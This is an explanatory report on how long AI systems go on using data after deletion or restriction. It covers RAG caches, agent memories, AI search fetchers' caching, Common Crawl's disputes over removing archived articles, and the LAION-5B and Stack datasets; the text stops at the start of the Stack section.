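# How long AI systems go on using data after it is deleted or restricted

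## What does it mean for an AI system to stop using data?

AI systems such as search assistants, customer-service chatbots and coding agents rarely work from original documents. They answer from copies that software made earlier: extracted text, numerical representations of that text, saved answers, summaries, and the parameters of a trained language model. When someone deletes an original or withdraws permission to use it, the copies remain until some process removes them. That process may run every few minutes or every few months, depending on where the copy is stored, and some stores have no such process. So a document can still affect the answers a company's AI system gives after it has been deleted from the company's files.

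### One document and its copies

In an invented example, a sales manager writes a six-page memo recording that one customer, Harlow Foods, gets an 18 percent discount, and saves it in a shared folder that the company's AI assistant can search. The memo is the source record, the original item that a person can later delete or restrict. Anything that software computes from the memo and stores is a derived copy.

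A program first extracts the plain text from the file and cuts it into passages, or chunks. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with 400 tokens shared between neighboring chunks. A 4,000-token memo therefore becomes nine chunks, and most of its text appears in two of them. A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The embeddings go into a vector index, a data structure for finding the ones closest to a query's embedding. When a colleague asks what Harlow pays, the assistant fetches the closest chunks and gives them to a language model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it lets a model quote a memo it never trained on.

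The system then stores copies of the answer. The assistant may keep one in a cache, a store of earlier answers, so that the next person who asks gets the same answer without a new search. A log records the question and the answer for debugging. If the assistant is an agent (a language model that carries out tasks over many steps and keeps notes between sessions), it may mention the discount in a weekly summary and later use that summary to write a customer profile. A nightly backup copies all of this. Some months later the company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on the company's own text. Training on text that mentions the discount makes small changes to a great many of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

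Agent notes are easy to overlook because no person wrote them. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) used a small language model to write memories of a set of long conversations. The model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Of the 35 secrets the researchers had planted, 14 appeared verbatim in at least one memory. Deleting the original messages does not remove those copies.

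To find such copies, a system needs provenance, a record of each derived copy's sources. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes deletion as following provenance in reverse: the system identifies the derived copies, invalidates them, removes the cached ones, and rebuilds the rest from material it is still allowed to use. Jarmak also calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory. In a much larger review, *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving stored data than into governing it or giving it up.

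Provenance helps little with the fine-tuned model. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in a model's parameters the way they could delete a row from a database. The reliable solution is to train a new model without the data. Methods that need less computation, called unlearning, are meant to make an existing model behave as if it had been trained without the data.

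### Deletion and restriction

If Harlow Foods stops being a customer and the manager erases the memo, the manager has deleted data. A restriction is an order that bars some people from using data, or bars its use for some purpose, though the data itself may still exist. For example, the manager could keep the memo but close it to everyone outside the finance department.

The law defines restriction more narrowly than this report does. The opening chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *General provisions*, defines restriction of processing as marking stored personal data in order to limit its future processing. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives examples: temporarily moving the data to another system, making it unavailable to users, or temporarily taking it off a website. In this report, restriction also covers data that is not personal, such as a web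 page that its publisher closes to AI crawlers but leaves open to readers.

A restriction can be harder to carry out than a deletion, because the right answer depends on who is asking. The assistant should go on quoting the memo to finance but answer a sales representative as if the memo did not exist. If it caches an answer derived from the memo for someone in finance and later serves it to the sales representative, the restriction has failed. This can happen even when every file permission is correct, because the memo's permissions were not applied to the cached answer.

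### Hidden, physically gone, or without effect

People use "removed" to mean three different things. Data is hidden when queries no longer return it. It is physically gone when its bytes have left storage. Its effects are gone when the system behaves like a never-exposed control, an otherwise identical system that never received the data. A system can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

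OpenAI's document-search service can hide a file from searches while keeping it in storage. According to the reference page *Delete vector store file*, the command removes a file from the searchable store, but deleting the file itself takes a separate command. OpenAI warns that search results may still include the file for a short period after its removal. Many databases similarly use soft deletion, which marks a record so that queries skip it. If no derived copies exist, a system with a soft-deleted memo can answer every question exactly as a control that was never exposed to the memo would, but anyone who steals the disk can still read the memo.

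Now suppose the company wipes the memo and all nine chunks from every disk but forgets the agent's weekly summary. Neither a search nor a forensic examination finds the memo, but the assistant still says 18 percent. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in experiments. When a secret was deleted but a summary of it remained, one question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. It never did so with matched agents that had not received the secret.

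The control matters because a correct answer alone does not prove that the data is still there. In *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a staff table from which one employee asks to have a salary band deleted. The database erases the value from storage. But the employee is a level-4 software engineer on the advertising team, and two colleagues with the same team, title and level are both in band B4, so anyone who can read the table can infer the deleted value. They call this the semantic gap, where a value has been deleted from storage but can still be inferred.

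Whether the system has failed here depends on what it is compared with. A control database that held every other entry but had never held this one would support the same guess. The deleted value therefore has no remaining effect, although this may not reassure the employee. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly propose, as one possible target, that deletion should make the value no easier to infer than it was before it was entered. Making it harder to infer than that would require deleting other people's data or more of the employee's own, and the choice of what else to delete can itself hint at the missing value.

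The same caution applies to models. Cooper and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because it generalises from other material. The never-exposed standard concerns only whether a given source still affects the system, so a system can meet it and still know about the subject.

### A formal version of "never exposed"

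Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, turned this comparison into a mathematical definition. They compare two runs of the same system. In the real run, a user Y gives data to a data collector X and later asks for its deletion, while everybody else, grouped together as the environment Z, goes on dealing with X. In the ideal run, Y stays silent from start to finish. When a run ends, a test D takes the contents of X's memory together with everything Z has observed, and outputs 0 or 1. The collector complies if, for every Y and Z that a computer could feasibly run and for every test D whatsoever,

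|Pr[D(real run) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal run) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

where ε(λ) is a quantity that becomes negligible as the security parameter λ grows. In words, no test can tell a collector that deleted the data from one that never had it.

Under this strict definition, the collector must also erase stored information that depends on the deleted data, which is more than the GDPR requires on the paper's reading. The collector may not share the data with outsiders, because it could not then take the data back (the paper has a weaker variant for collectors that share data and forward deletion requests). Even a gap between two files on a disk can violate the definition, since it may reveal the size of the deleted file. A collector can hardly comply without tracking where each user's data goes, which again means recording provenance. The definition also assumes that the collector is honest. Because a dishonest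 collector could keep a secret copy, a collector generally cannot prove to a user that it has deleted anything.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that Garg and colleagues' definition requires strong privacy as well as deletion, because outside observers must be unable to tell that the data was ever present. A public forum would fail as soon as another user read a post, even if the forum faithfully deleted it afterwards. Godin and Lamontagne's alternative drops the privacy requirement. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) proposes deletion-as-control, which lets the deleting user talk freely with everyone else and takes effect as soon as the user deletes. Garg and colleagues make their comparison only at the end of the run, after every deletion request has finished, so their definition tests whether a system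 has forgotten something but not how long it took.

### Measuring the delay

Database engineers can measure how long a single store takes to delete data. *Lethe* (Sarkar, Papon and colleagues, 2020) studies log-structured merge trees, the storage design behind Cassandra, RocksDB and other widely used databases. Instead of overwriting data in place, these databases collect new entries in memory, write them to disk as sorted files, and move them down through successively larger levels. A deletion adds an entry called a tombstone, which cancels the older entry with the same key. The older entry can remain on disk until compaction, a background job that merges files and discards cancelled entries, has carried the tombstone to the lowest level. Delete persistence latency is the time from the insertion of the tombstone to the end of that last compaction.

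In ordinary engines of this type, the latency has no upper limit. Compaction starts when a level fills up, so a tombstone may stay near the top indefinitely in a database that receives few new keys. Lethe, an engine that Sarkar and colleagues built, prioritizes files with old tombstones and lets the operator set a maximum latency, but it rewrites 4 to 25 percent more data.

Delete persistence latency covers the stretch between hidden and physically gone, inside one database. For an AI system the more useful quantity is deletion lag, the time from a deletion or restriction until the data no longer affects the system's outputs. It has a simple form:

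lag of a store = time to notice the change + time to pass it on + time to clean up

deletion lag of the system = the largest lag among the stores that feed its outputs

The time to notice runs until a process detects that the source record has changed. Passing on means notifying the store in question, and cleaning up means removing or replacing the affected copies there. Google Cloud's schedule in *Data deletion on Google Cloud* (updated May 2024) includes recognisable versions of all three. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow. For a deleted project, Google then sends a signal to the products that hold the project's data, repeating it if necessary until they acknowledge it. Deletion generally takes about two months from the request in active systems and up to six months in backups. These times are for deletion from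 storage, so a customer's AI system may stop using the data much sooner, or much later if copies exist elsewhere.

Delays add up when one store fills from another. A cache can save an answer a second before the index drops the memo, and the cache's expiry period starts only when it saves the answer. In the worst case, the lag of a derived copy is the lag of the store it came from plus the copy's own three delays. A system with good provenance can avoid this buildup by sending the deletion to every store at once, as long as no store can refill from one that still holds the deleted data.

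The table applies this to the Harlow memo, for a model that trains on the shared folder. The numbers are invented, and they are upper limits. With an hourly sync, for example, the limit is an hour, but the average time to notice is half an hour.

| Store | Fills from | Notice | Pass on | Clean up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector index | Shared folder | 1 hour (hourly sync) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
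| Answer cache | Vector index | none | none | 24 hours (expiry) | 25 hours 15 minutes |
| Agent summary | Vector index | never | – | no expiry | no limit |
| Fine-tuned model | Shared folder | none | none | 6 months (replacement) | 6 months |

The system's deletion lag is the largest entry in the last column, so the lag has no limit. An administrator who checks the index after lunch will find the memo gone and may reasonably believe that the deletion is complete.

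Syncing every minute instead of every hour would cut the lag of the index and the cache by 59 minutes but leave the system's lag unchanged. Rebuilding the summary from the index once a week would cut the summary's lag to seven days, one hour and 15 minutes. The system's lag would then fall to six months, determined by the model alone. This assumes that the replacement model is trained on files collected after the deletion. If the company froze the new training set the day before the manager erased the memo, the new model would be trained on the discount too, and the wait would be closer to a year.

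The table leaves out logs and backups because the AI system in this example doesn't use them to produce answers. They would belong there if the company trained a model on its logs, or restored a backup from before the deletion and so put the memo back in the folder, where the next hourly sync would pick it up.

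## How long do AI search tools use a web page after it is changed, blocked or deleted?

With enough effort, the company in the Harlow example can search its own disks for copies of the memo, but a web publisher can't do the same because other companies hold the copies. The publisher controls only the source record, here the page, and can delete it or attach instructions for visiting software. Search companies and AI vendors decide when to revisit the page, whether to follow the instructions, and what to do with the text they already have.

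### Two routes into an answer

In the older method, a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) downloads a page before anyone asks about it, and a search company adds the text to its index. An AI search tool queries the index and gives the results to a language model. If the page changes or disappears, the index normally keeps the old text until the crawler comes back. John Mueller of Google wrote that search engines revisit some pages several times a day and others once every few months (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates*).

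The other route is a live fetch, in which the AI tool downloads the page when a user's question calls for it. The first user should therefore get the current text, but the vendor can keep the downloaded copy and answer later questions from it. Anthropic's developer page *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool caches results and may not return the latest version.

Some products can use either live pages or stored copies. OpenAI's *Web search* describes live access as the default, with a setting that limits the model to indexed and cached pages.

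The first part of the deletion lag is the time before a search tool detects the change, which depends on how the tool gets the page. If it uses an index, this lasts until the next crawl. If it fetches the page, this lasts as long as the vendor keeps using its copy without checking the original.

### What publishers can ask for

Publishers mostly rely on robots.txt, noindex and Cache-Control, which apply to different steps. In robots.txt, a text file on the website, a publisher lists which crawlers may download which pages. The file covers only downloading, so a vendor can follow a new rule and still hold a copy it made the day before. With noindex, a tag inside a page, a publisher asks search engines to leave the page out of their results.

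The Cache-Control header is a line of information that a server sends with a page to control how copies are reused. Under "no-store", a cache may not keep a copy. Under "no-cache", it may keep one but must check with the server before each reuse. "Private" prohibits storage in any cache shared by several users, and "max-age=60" allows reuse for 60 seconds. The web's technical standards do not force vendors to follow any of these instructions.

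A noindex tag doesn't work on a page blocked by robots.txt if the crawler obeys the block, because the crawler never opens the page to read the tag. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, the company's Atlas browser may still show the link and title of a blocked page if OpenAI learned the address elsewhere. To prevent that, a publisher has to add noindex and allow the crawler to read the page.

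### Test pages with hidden codes

AI vendors' storage is private, so few outsiders can see how long a vendor keeps a page it has fetched. To work around this, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, served test pages from two websites of their own between 15 September and 10 November 2026 and logged every request. Each page contained codes that nobody could guess, and each page's address carried a tag showing which AI service they had given it to.

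In a typical test, the researchers asked a service about a page, which made the service download it. They waited, in some tests changed the page, and then asked for a different code from the same page. If the service gave the right code and the server log showed no new request, the service had kept a copy of the page and was not just repeating its earlier answer. Each new version had new codes, so the answer also showed which version of the page the service had used.

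The study covered the programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and the consumer apps of ten services, eight of which went through the reuse test. Google's page-reading tool was too erratic on the test sites for most of the controlled experiments, so the main results are for the other three vendors.

| Measurement by Chen and colleagues | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
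| Service downloads a page again | after about 30 minutes | by 32 to 33 hours | not within three days |
| Typical lag behind a live public counter | about 1 hour | about 8 hours | about 11 hours |
| First new request after the repair of a "not found" page | after about 25 minutes | none seen | none in about 11 hours |
| Service rereads robots.txt | no requests seen | no requests identified | after 60 to 70 minutes |

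All three vendors answered one customer's question with a page downloaded for another, so a user can receive an old copy of a page they have never asked about. Among the apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between separate logins every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI downloaded the page again for each question.

The Cache-Control header made almost no difference to how long the tools reused a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings and asked about each page again at intervals of up to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes under every setting, and xAI never downloaded a page again during that test, even when the page was marked "no-store". Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October, when its tool began to download "no-store" pages for every question, but it still reused pages marked "private" or "no-cache". Because this change happened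 during the study, all these figures may not hold at other times. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier audit which found that ChatGPT and Claude reused pages for only 10 to 15 minutes.

The vendors could shorten these delays with little extra traffic by using conditional requests, in which the server sends a page only if it has changed since a given date. None of the three API fetchers made such a request.

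#### Old answers after a new download

The 30-minute figure describes when OpenAI downloads a page, but its answers don't always use the downloaded version. In about 60 percent of follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a page but answered from the old one. Anthropic's service never did this.

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool answers from a stored copy of the page and uses the new download only to refresh that copy for the next question. Outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than updated ones, as if the model had not read a new page. The server also received one request per question, about three seconds in, whichever version the answer used. Chen and colleagues call this explanation a guess because they could not see inside the tool.

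If they are right, a correction reaches users one question late. For a busy page, that might mean a few seconds. For a page people rarely ask about, the next question could come days later and still get the old text, if the copy had lasted that long. The publisher's server log would be misleading in both cases, because it would show that OpenAI had collected the new version.

#### Public pages

The test sites were new and obscure, and vendors may treat established sites differently. So Chen and colleagues also asked the tools about eight public counters, such as the height of the Ethereum blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. Because the counters only go up, the number in an answer shows how old the information is. Google's answers were almost always current. The table gives the typical lags for the other three tools.

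The worst cases matter more for deletion than the typical ones. On a counter run by the US standards agency NIST and marked "no-store", an instruction not to store copies, most of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than ten days old. In a separate test on 90 frequently updated homepages, 65 percent of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7 percent from copies more than a week old. Anthropic's figures are this precise because its tool reports when it downloaded each page, which the OpenAI, xAI and Google tools did not do in these tests.

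#### Does robots.txt apply to a live fetch?

Only Anthropic's fetcher visibly checked robots.txt. OpenAI says on its crawler page that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its live fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* interprets this as OpenAI treating the fetcher as a stand-in for a person browsing.

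The robots.txt standard gives that view some support, because it defines rules for automated crawlers and doesn't mention visits that a user triggers. Nobody expects a browser to check the file before opening a link. But a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI fetcher hands the page to software, which arguably brings the fetcher under robots.txt. Their finding that a page fetched for one user is then used to answer others strengthens this objection.

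Anthropic says that its bots respect robots.txt, including for live fetches. Its fetcher keeps a copy of robots.txt for about an hour, so it can miss a new block for that long. The study doesn't show what happens to already stored copies of a page after a block, because both test sites allowed every crawler throughout.

### When the page is gone

Chen and colleagues changed working pages and repaired broken ones, but they did not delete a working page and then keep asking about it. Their results still imply that, while a service answers from a stored copy, deleted text should last at least as long as outdated text, because the service sends no request and so cannot detect that the page is gone.

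It is less clear whether the service discards the old text or falls back on it when it checks a page and receives an error. Google's answers about the public counters suggest that a service can fall back on the old text. On two of the counters, Google's tool sometimes reported a failed fetch but still gave an outdated value, in some cases about 60 hours old. In the repair test, by contrast, Anthropic's service retained an error for as long as the researchers watched. If it retained the error from a deleted page equally well, that page would stay out of its answers.

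*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the direct evidence on deletion, although its subject is how easily an ordinary person can get a post cited by AI search tools. The researchers wrote 27 articles, placing one on each of three topics (an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion) on each of nine publishing platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognize its material in an answer even without a link.

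Liu and colleagues then asked ten AI search tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services) the same questions every day for 15 days. ByteDance's Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day and reached 34 citations by day 10. ChatGPT did not cite it until days 3 to 5. After the measurements on day 11, the researchers deleted all 27 articles and kept asking the questions.

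Citations fell after the articles were deleted but did not stop. On days 12 to 15, Doubao still cited the deleted articles on the invented concept, and several other services cited them at low rates. By day 12, the services no longer cited the opinion articles. Citations of the articles on the invented product shifted after the deletion from Qwen, which stopped citing them, to Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao.

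Some services were still citing the articles when observation ended on day 15, only four days after the deletion, so the test gives a minimum for the lag but no maximum. The researchers deleted every article at once, which left no comparison group, so some of the drop in citations might have happened anyway as the articles aged. The citations that continued after the deletion must have come from stored copies of some kind, because the invented concept had no presence on the web before the experiment. Liu and colleagues mention cached pages, slow index updates and outdated retrieval data as possible causes, but testing the services from outside cannot show which of these was responsible.

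### Private code in Microsoft Copilot

The index route failed on a larger scale in a case from 2024 and 2025. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories, which the owner can make public or private. In August 2024 the Israeli security company Lasso began investigating a claim that ChatGPT was exposing private repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes a test on one of the company's own repositories, which someone had briefly made public by mistake and then made private again.

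GitHub returned a "not found" error for the repository. ChatGPT's answers sometimes indicated that the repository existed but included none of its contents. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, returned actual data from when the repository was public. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed the pages then and kept copies, which anyone could also open through a link beside the search results.

To look for other cases, Lasso took a list of organizations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024, checked which were no longer available on GitHub, and searched Bing for copies of those. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organizations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The copies contained more than 300 passwords, keys and similar secrets. Making a repository private could not make its exposed secrets safe again, so Lasso advised the affected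 organizations to replace them.

Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but soon closed public access to the copies. Microsoft removed the cache links in December 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025), whereas public access was restricted in January 2025, according to a Lasso press release (2025).

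The fix stopped people from seeing the copies, but Copilot could still use them. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso read a news report about a tool for getting around the safety controls of Microsoft's AI services. The tool's repository was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot reproduced code from it.

Lasso sells security products for companies that use AI, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result. Microsoft did not answer TechCrunch, and neither did the companies Lasso had named as affected, except Amazon. After publication, Amazon denied that the problem affected it, and Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research. Lasso extracted the 20,580 repositories from Bing's cache, but it gave only individual examples of getting contents out of Copilot itself.

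The case also doesn't show how long Copilot kept using the data after it was restricted. Lasso did not report when each repository became private, so nobody can work out how long the copies had remained available after that. It also did not report when Copilot lost access.

### Removal tools and stated times

Site owners can use Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* to ask Google to hide a page from its search results without waiting for a crawler to return. Google usually processes a request within a day and may refuse it. A successful request hides the page for about six months, though Google can still crawl it during that time. After that, the page can reappear.

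To make the removal permanent, the owner has to delete the content so that the server returns a "not found" or "gone" code, put the page behind a password, or add noindex. Google tells owners not to use robots.txt for this purpose. If an owner deletes a page and also blocks its address in robots.txt, a crawler that obeys the block cannot visit the address to detect that the page is gone.

People who don't own a site can use Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool, which updates a search result after the page has changed or disappeared. Google rejects the request if the information is still on the live page. If nobody files a request, the wait depends on Google's crawl schedule. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google can take several weeks to months to detect that a page is gone.

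Both tools change only Google's search results. Owners must also find every address where the same content appears, because Google handles each one separately. Chen and colleagues found that the AI fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also treat an address as a different page when something is added to the end of it. One article can therefore have several stored copies of different ages, depending on which links users pasted into their questions.

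OpenAI says its search system can take about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt file. Once a block on OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, takes effect, ChatGPT's search answers should not show the site's content, though the site may still appear as a link. Publishers have to block the company's training crawler separately.

OpenAI commits to less when a page changes or disappears. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode for organizations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI does not promise to refresh its copy of any particular address within a set time, and it warns that results may not include the date on which it stored a page. It advises customers who need proof that a page was current to use another source.

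Developers have the most direct control over a fetched copy. With the newest version of Anthropic's fetch tool, they can turn off the cache and get a fresh download. Chen and colleagues found no equivalent at OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services they tested showed ordinary users how old a page was. Publishers can request fresh downloads through the Cache-Control header, but vendors can choose whether to follow it.

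## When does an opt-out reach the data that models are trained on?

AI search tools usually revisit a web page eventually, but a training dataset is fixed. An organization builds it from pages collected up to a certain day and publishes it, and others may train models on it for years. If a publisher closes a site to crawlers after that day, the next dataset can leave the site out, but the existing one still contains it.

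### From crawl to retired model

Much of the text in training datasets comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that publishes a free archive of the web. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes the archive as central to most AI training efforts. A page passes through up to six stages as it goes from a website into a model and then out of use.

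| Stage | What happens | What would keep the page out or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A crawler downloads the page | The publisher blocks the crawler before it visits |
| Archive | Common Crawl publishes the month's pages as a snapshot | Common Crawl replaces the files that contain the page |
| Filtered dataset | Another organization selects usable text from one or more snapshots | The organization issues a new version, and users switch to it |
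| Training run | A developer trains a model on several datasets | The developer filters out the page before training |
| Release | People use the model or download its weights | The developer retrains the model or changes its weights |
| Retirement | The developer stops offering the model | Anyone else who has the weights stops using them too |

The publisher controls only the first of these steps. Suppose a newspaper blocks Common Crawl on 1 March 2025, a week after the crawler copied its site. A research group includes the February snapshot in a dataset that it publishes in June. A developer trains a model on the dataset in the autumn, releases the model in February 2026 and retires it a year later. Although the crawler obeyed the block immediately, the newspaper's articles could affect the model's answers for almost two years afterwards. Another developer could train a new model on the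 same dataset in 2027, so the deletion lag has no upper limit while anyone still trains on that dataset.

Old datasets stay popular. Google built C4 from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, so a block that a publisher set up in 2023 had no effect on it. Developers downloaded C4 almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, according to Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024). PPC Land counts more than 50 other datasets based on Common Crawl, each a separate copy with its own maintainers and users.

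### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

Common Crawl says that it obeys robots.txt, and its dispute with publishers is mainly about pages it had already collected.

In July 2023 the New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove Times articles from its archive. In its later lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper said the archive held at least 16 million Times records. In November 2023 a Times spokesperson said the company was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

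The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, began a similar exchange in July 2024. It announced that by 2 September Common Crawl had stopped copying the websites of a number of Danish media companies and had agreed to review its existing datasets. Stopping the new copying therefore took about two months at most. Removing the old copies took longer. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that it had removed approximately 50 percent of the Danish content. Other publishers that kept asking were told that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

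On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner. He had searched the archive itself and, by PPC Land's account, found large quantities of articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others. The storage system records when each file last changed, and none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. (Common Crawl adds new files with every crawl, so this presumably refers to edits of files already published.)

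Reisner also tested the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way for a non-programmer to look inside the archive. The page showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contain Times articles. It gave similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains in some crawls. At least one publisher had concluded from the search page that its articles were gone, but anyone who downloaded the archive files still received them.

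Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) and denied lying to publishers. He explained that the archive uses WARC, a standard format for web archives, and that Common Crawl cannot edit published files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how the indexes are generated, not what is in storage. He added that nobody at Common Crawl had described the removal work as instantaneous or complete. He did not mention the 2016 modification dates.

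This reply supports Reisner's main finding, because if Common Crawl doesn't edit published files, the old articles are still in them. It is harder to reconcile with the lawyer's letter, which said that half of the Danish content had been removed from the archive. Perhaps the percentages referred to addresses hidden from the index. Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from.

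Whether the files have to be permanent is also debatable. A WARC file holds many pages one after another, and the index records the position of each, so cutting out one page shifts the pages after it and makes the index wrong. But Common Crawl could write a new file without the page, correct the index and delete the old file, much as a database does during compaction. In its terms of use, Common Crawl reserves the right to remove any content at any time. The practical objections are that the archive runs to many petabytes, the staff is small, and researchers who cite a particular snapshot could no longer repeat their work exactly.

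On the same day as Reisner's article, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million Dutch news articles at the group's request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. Piracy Monitor does not report how Common Crawl was removing them or whether anyone had checked that they were gone, and Skrenta's description of the files makes it doubtful that the articles left the archive.

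#### Legal letters in 2026

*Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) is a letter that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, sent to Common Crawl on 29 April. The Alliance wrote that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without success. It asked Common Crawl to remove content swiftly on request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI. It also asked how often the crawler rereads robots.txt, because Common Crawl says only that it does so "periodically".

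In June a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group alleged Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was complying, then claimed much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta had earlier told The Atlantic that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. He declined to comment on the letter.

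Common Crawl has kept publishing monthly crawls since then and has not announced on its blog that it deleted anything from older ones. In 2026 it also began offering parts of the archive through Hugging Face as an experiment, so a complete deletion would now have to cover Hugging Face as well.

Both sides have money at stake. Publishers want to sell licenses to AI companies, which is harder when the same articles are available for free. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, though Skrenta says that no donor controls what it collects or removes.

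### Filtering old snapshots before training

An opt-out can take effect even if the archive never changes, because a developer can check which owners have opted out just before training and remove their pages from every snapshot, including old ones.

Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model released in September 2025, retroactively filtered their web crawl to comply with the EU's copyright directive, keeping pages whose owners had not opted out. This lets a publisher opt out at any time before the developer filters the data, even after the page has been crawled. For a page crawled in 2016, that can mean an extra nine years. An opt-out that arrives after the filter's cutoff date, even by a week, has to wait for the next model.

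Developers need a list of opt-outs to do this. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of every legal request it had received in September 2025, because many people who use its data did not know about the requests. Tobitt reports that by June 2026 the list included more than 900 news websites under the News/Media Alliance's entry. The Alliance had attached a long list of domains to its April letter, so Common Crawl seems to have met that part of the request within six weeks.

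The News/Media Alliance objects that the registry only records who asked to be excluded from crawls, with no instruction to stop using pages already collected. Developers are free to ignore it. A list of domains also does not cover copies of an article on other people's websites.

Publishers can't easily find out who has ignored the list, either. Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher, suggested in a 2024 report that Common Crawl require attribution from anyone who uses its data, which would let publishers see which models drew on the archive. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the report and did not plan to adopt the idea. "We can't police that whole thing," he said.

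### Two datasets that were revised

#### LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of captions and web links for more than five billion images, which it found through Common Crawl. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed a little over eight months later, on 30 August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

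LAION-5B holds links to images, not the images, so when someone takes an image off the web, people who use the link later get nothing, even without a new version of the dataset. But anyone who had downloaded the images in 2022 still had them, and LAION could only offer information to help those people find and remove the matching entries. C4 contains the text of its pages, so deleting a page from the web has no effect on it.

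The withdrawal did not change any trained model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, remained on Hugging Face for most of those eight months. Thiel had recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had additional safeguards. Runway, which had published the model there, took it down around the time the cleaned dataset came out. By then many people had their own copies or had built other models from it.

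BREIN has met the same difficulty in the Netherlands. After it forced the withdrawal of a Dutch training dataset, its director said it was hard to determine whether, and how much, AI companies had already used the data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*. In another case, BREIN took a model, GEITje-7B, offline because its training data included tens of thousands of Dutch books from an illegal source, Piracy Monitor reports. This stops new downloads but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

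#### The Stack

The Stack is a collection of openly licensed source code from GitHub. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, created it to train models that write code. Programmers can check whether their repositories are included and ask BigCode to remove them.

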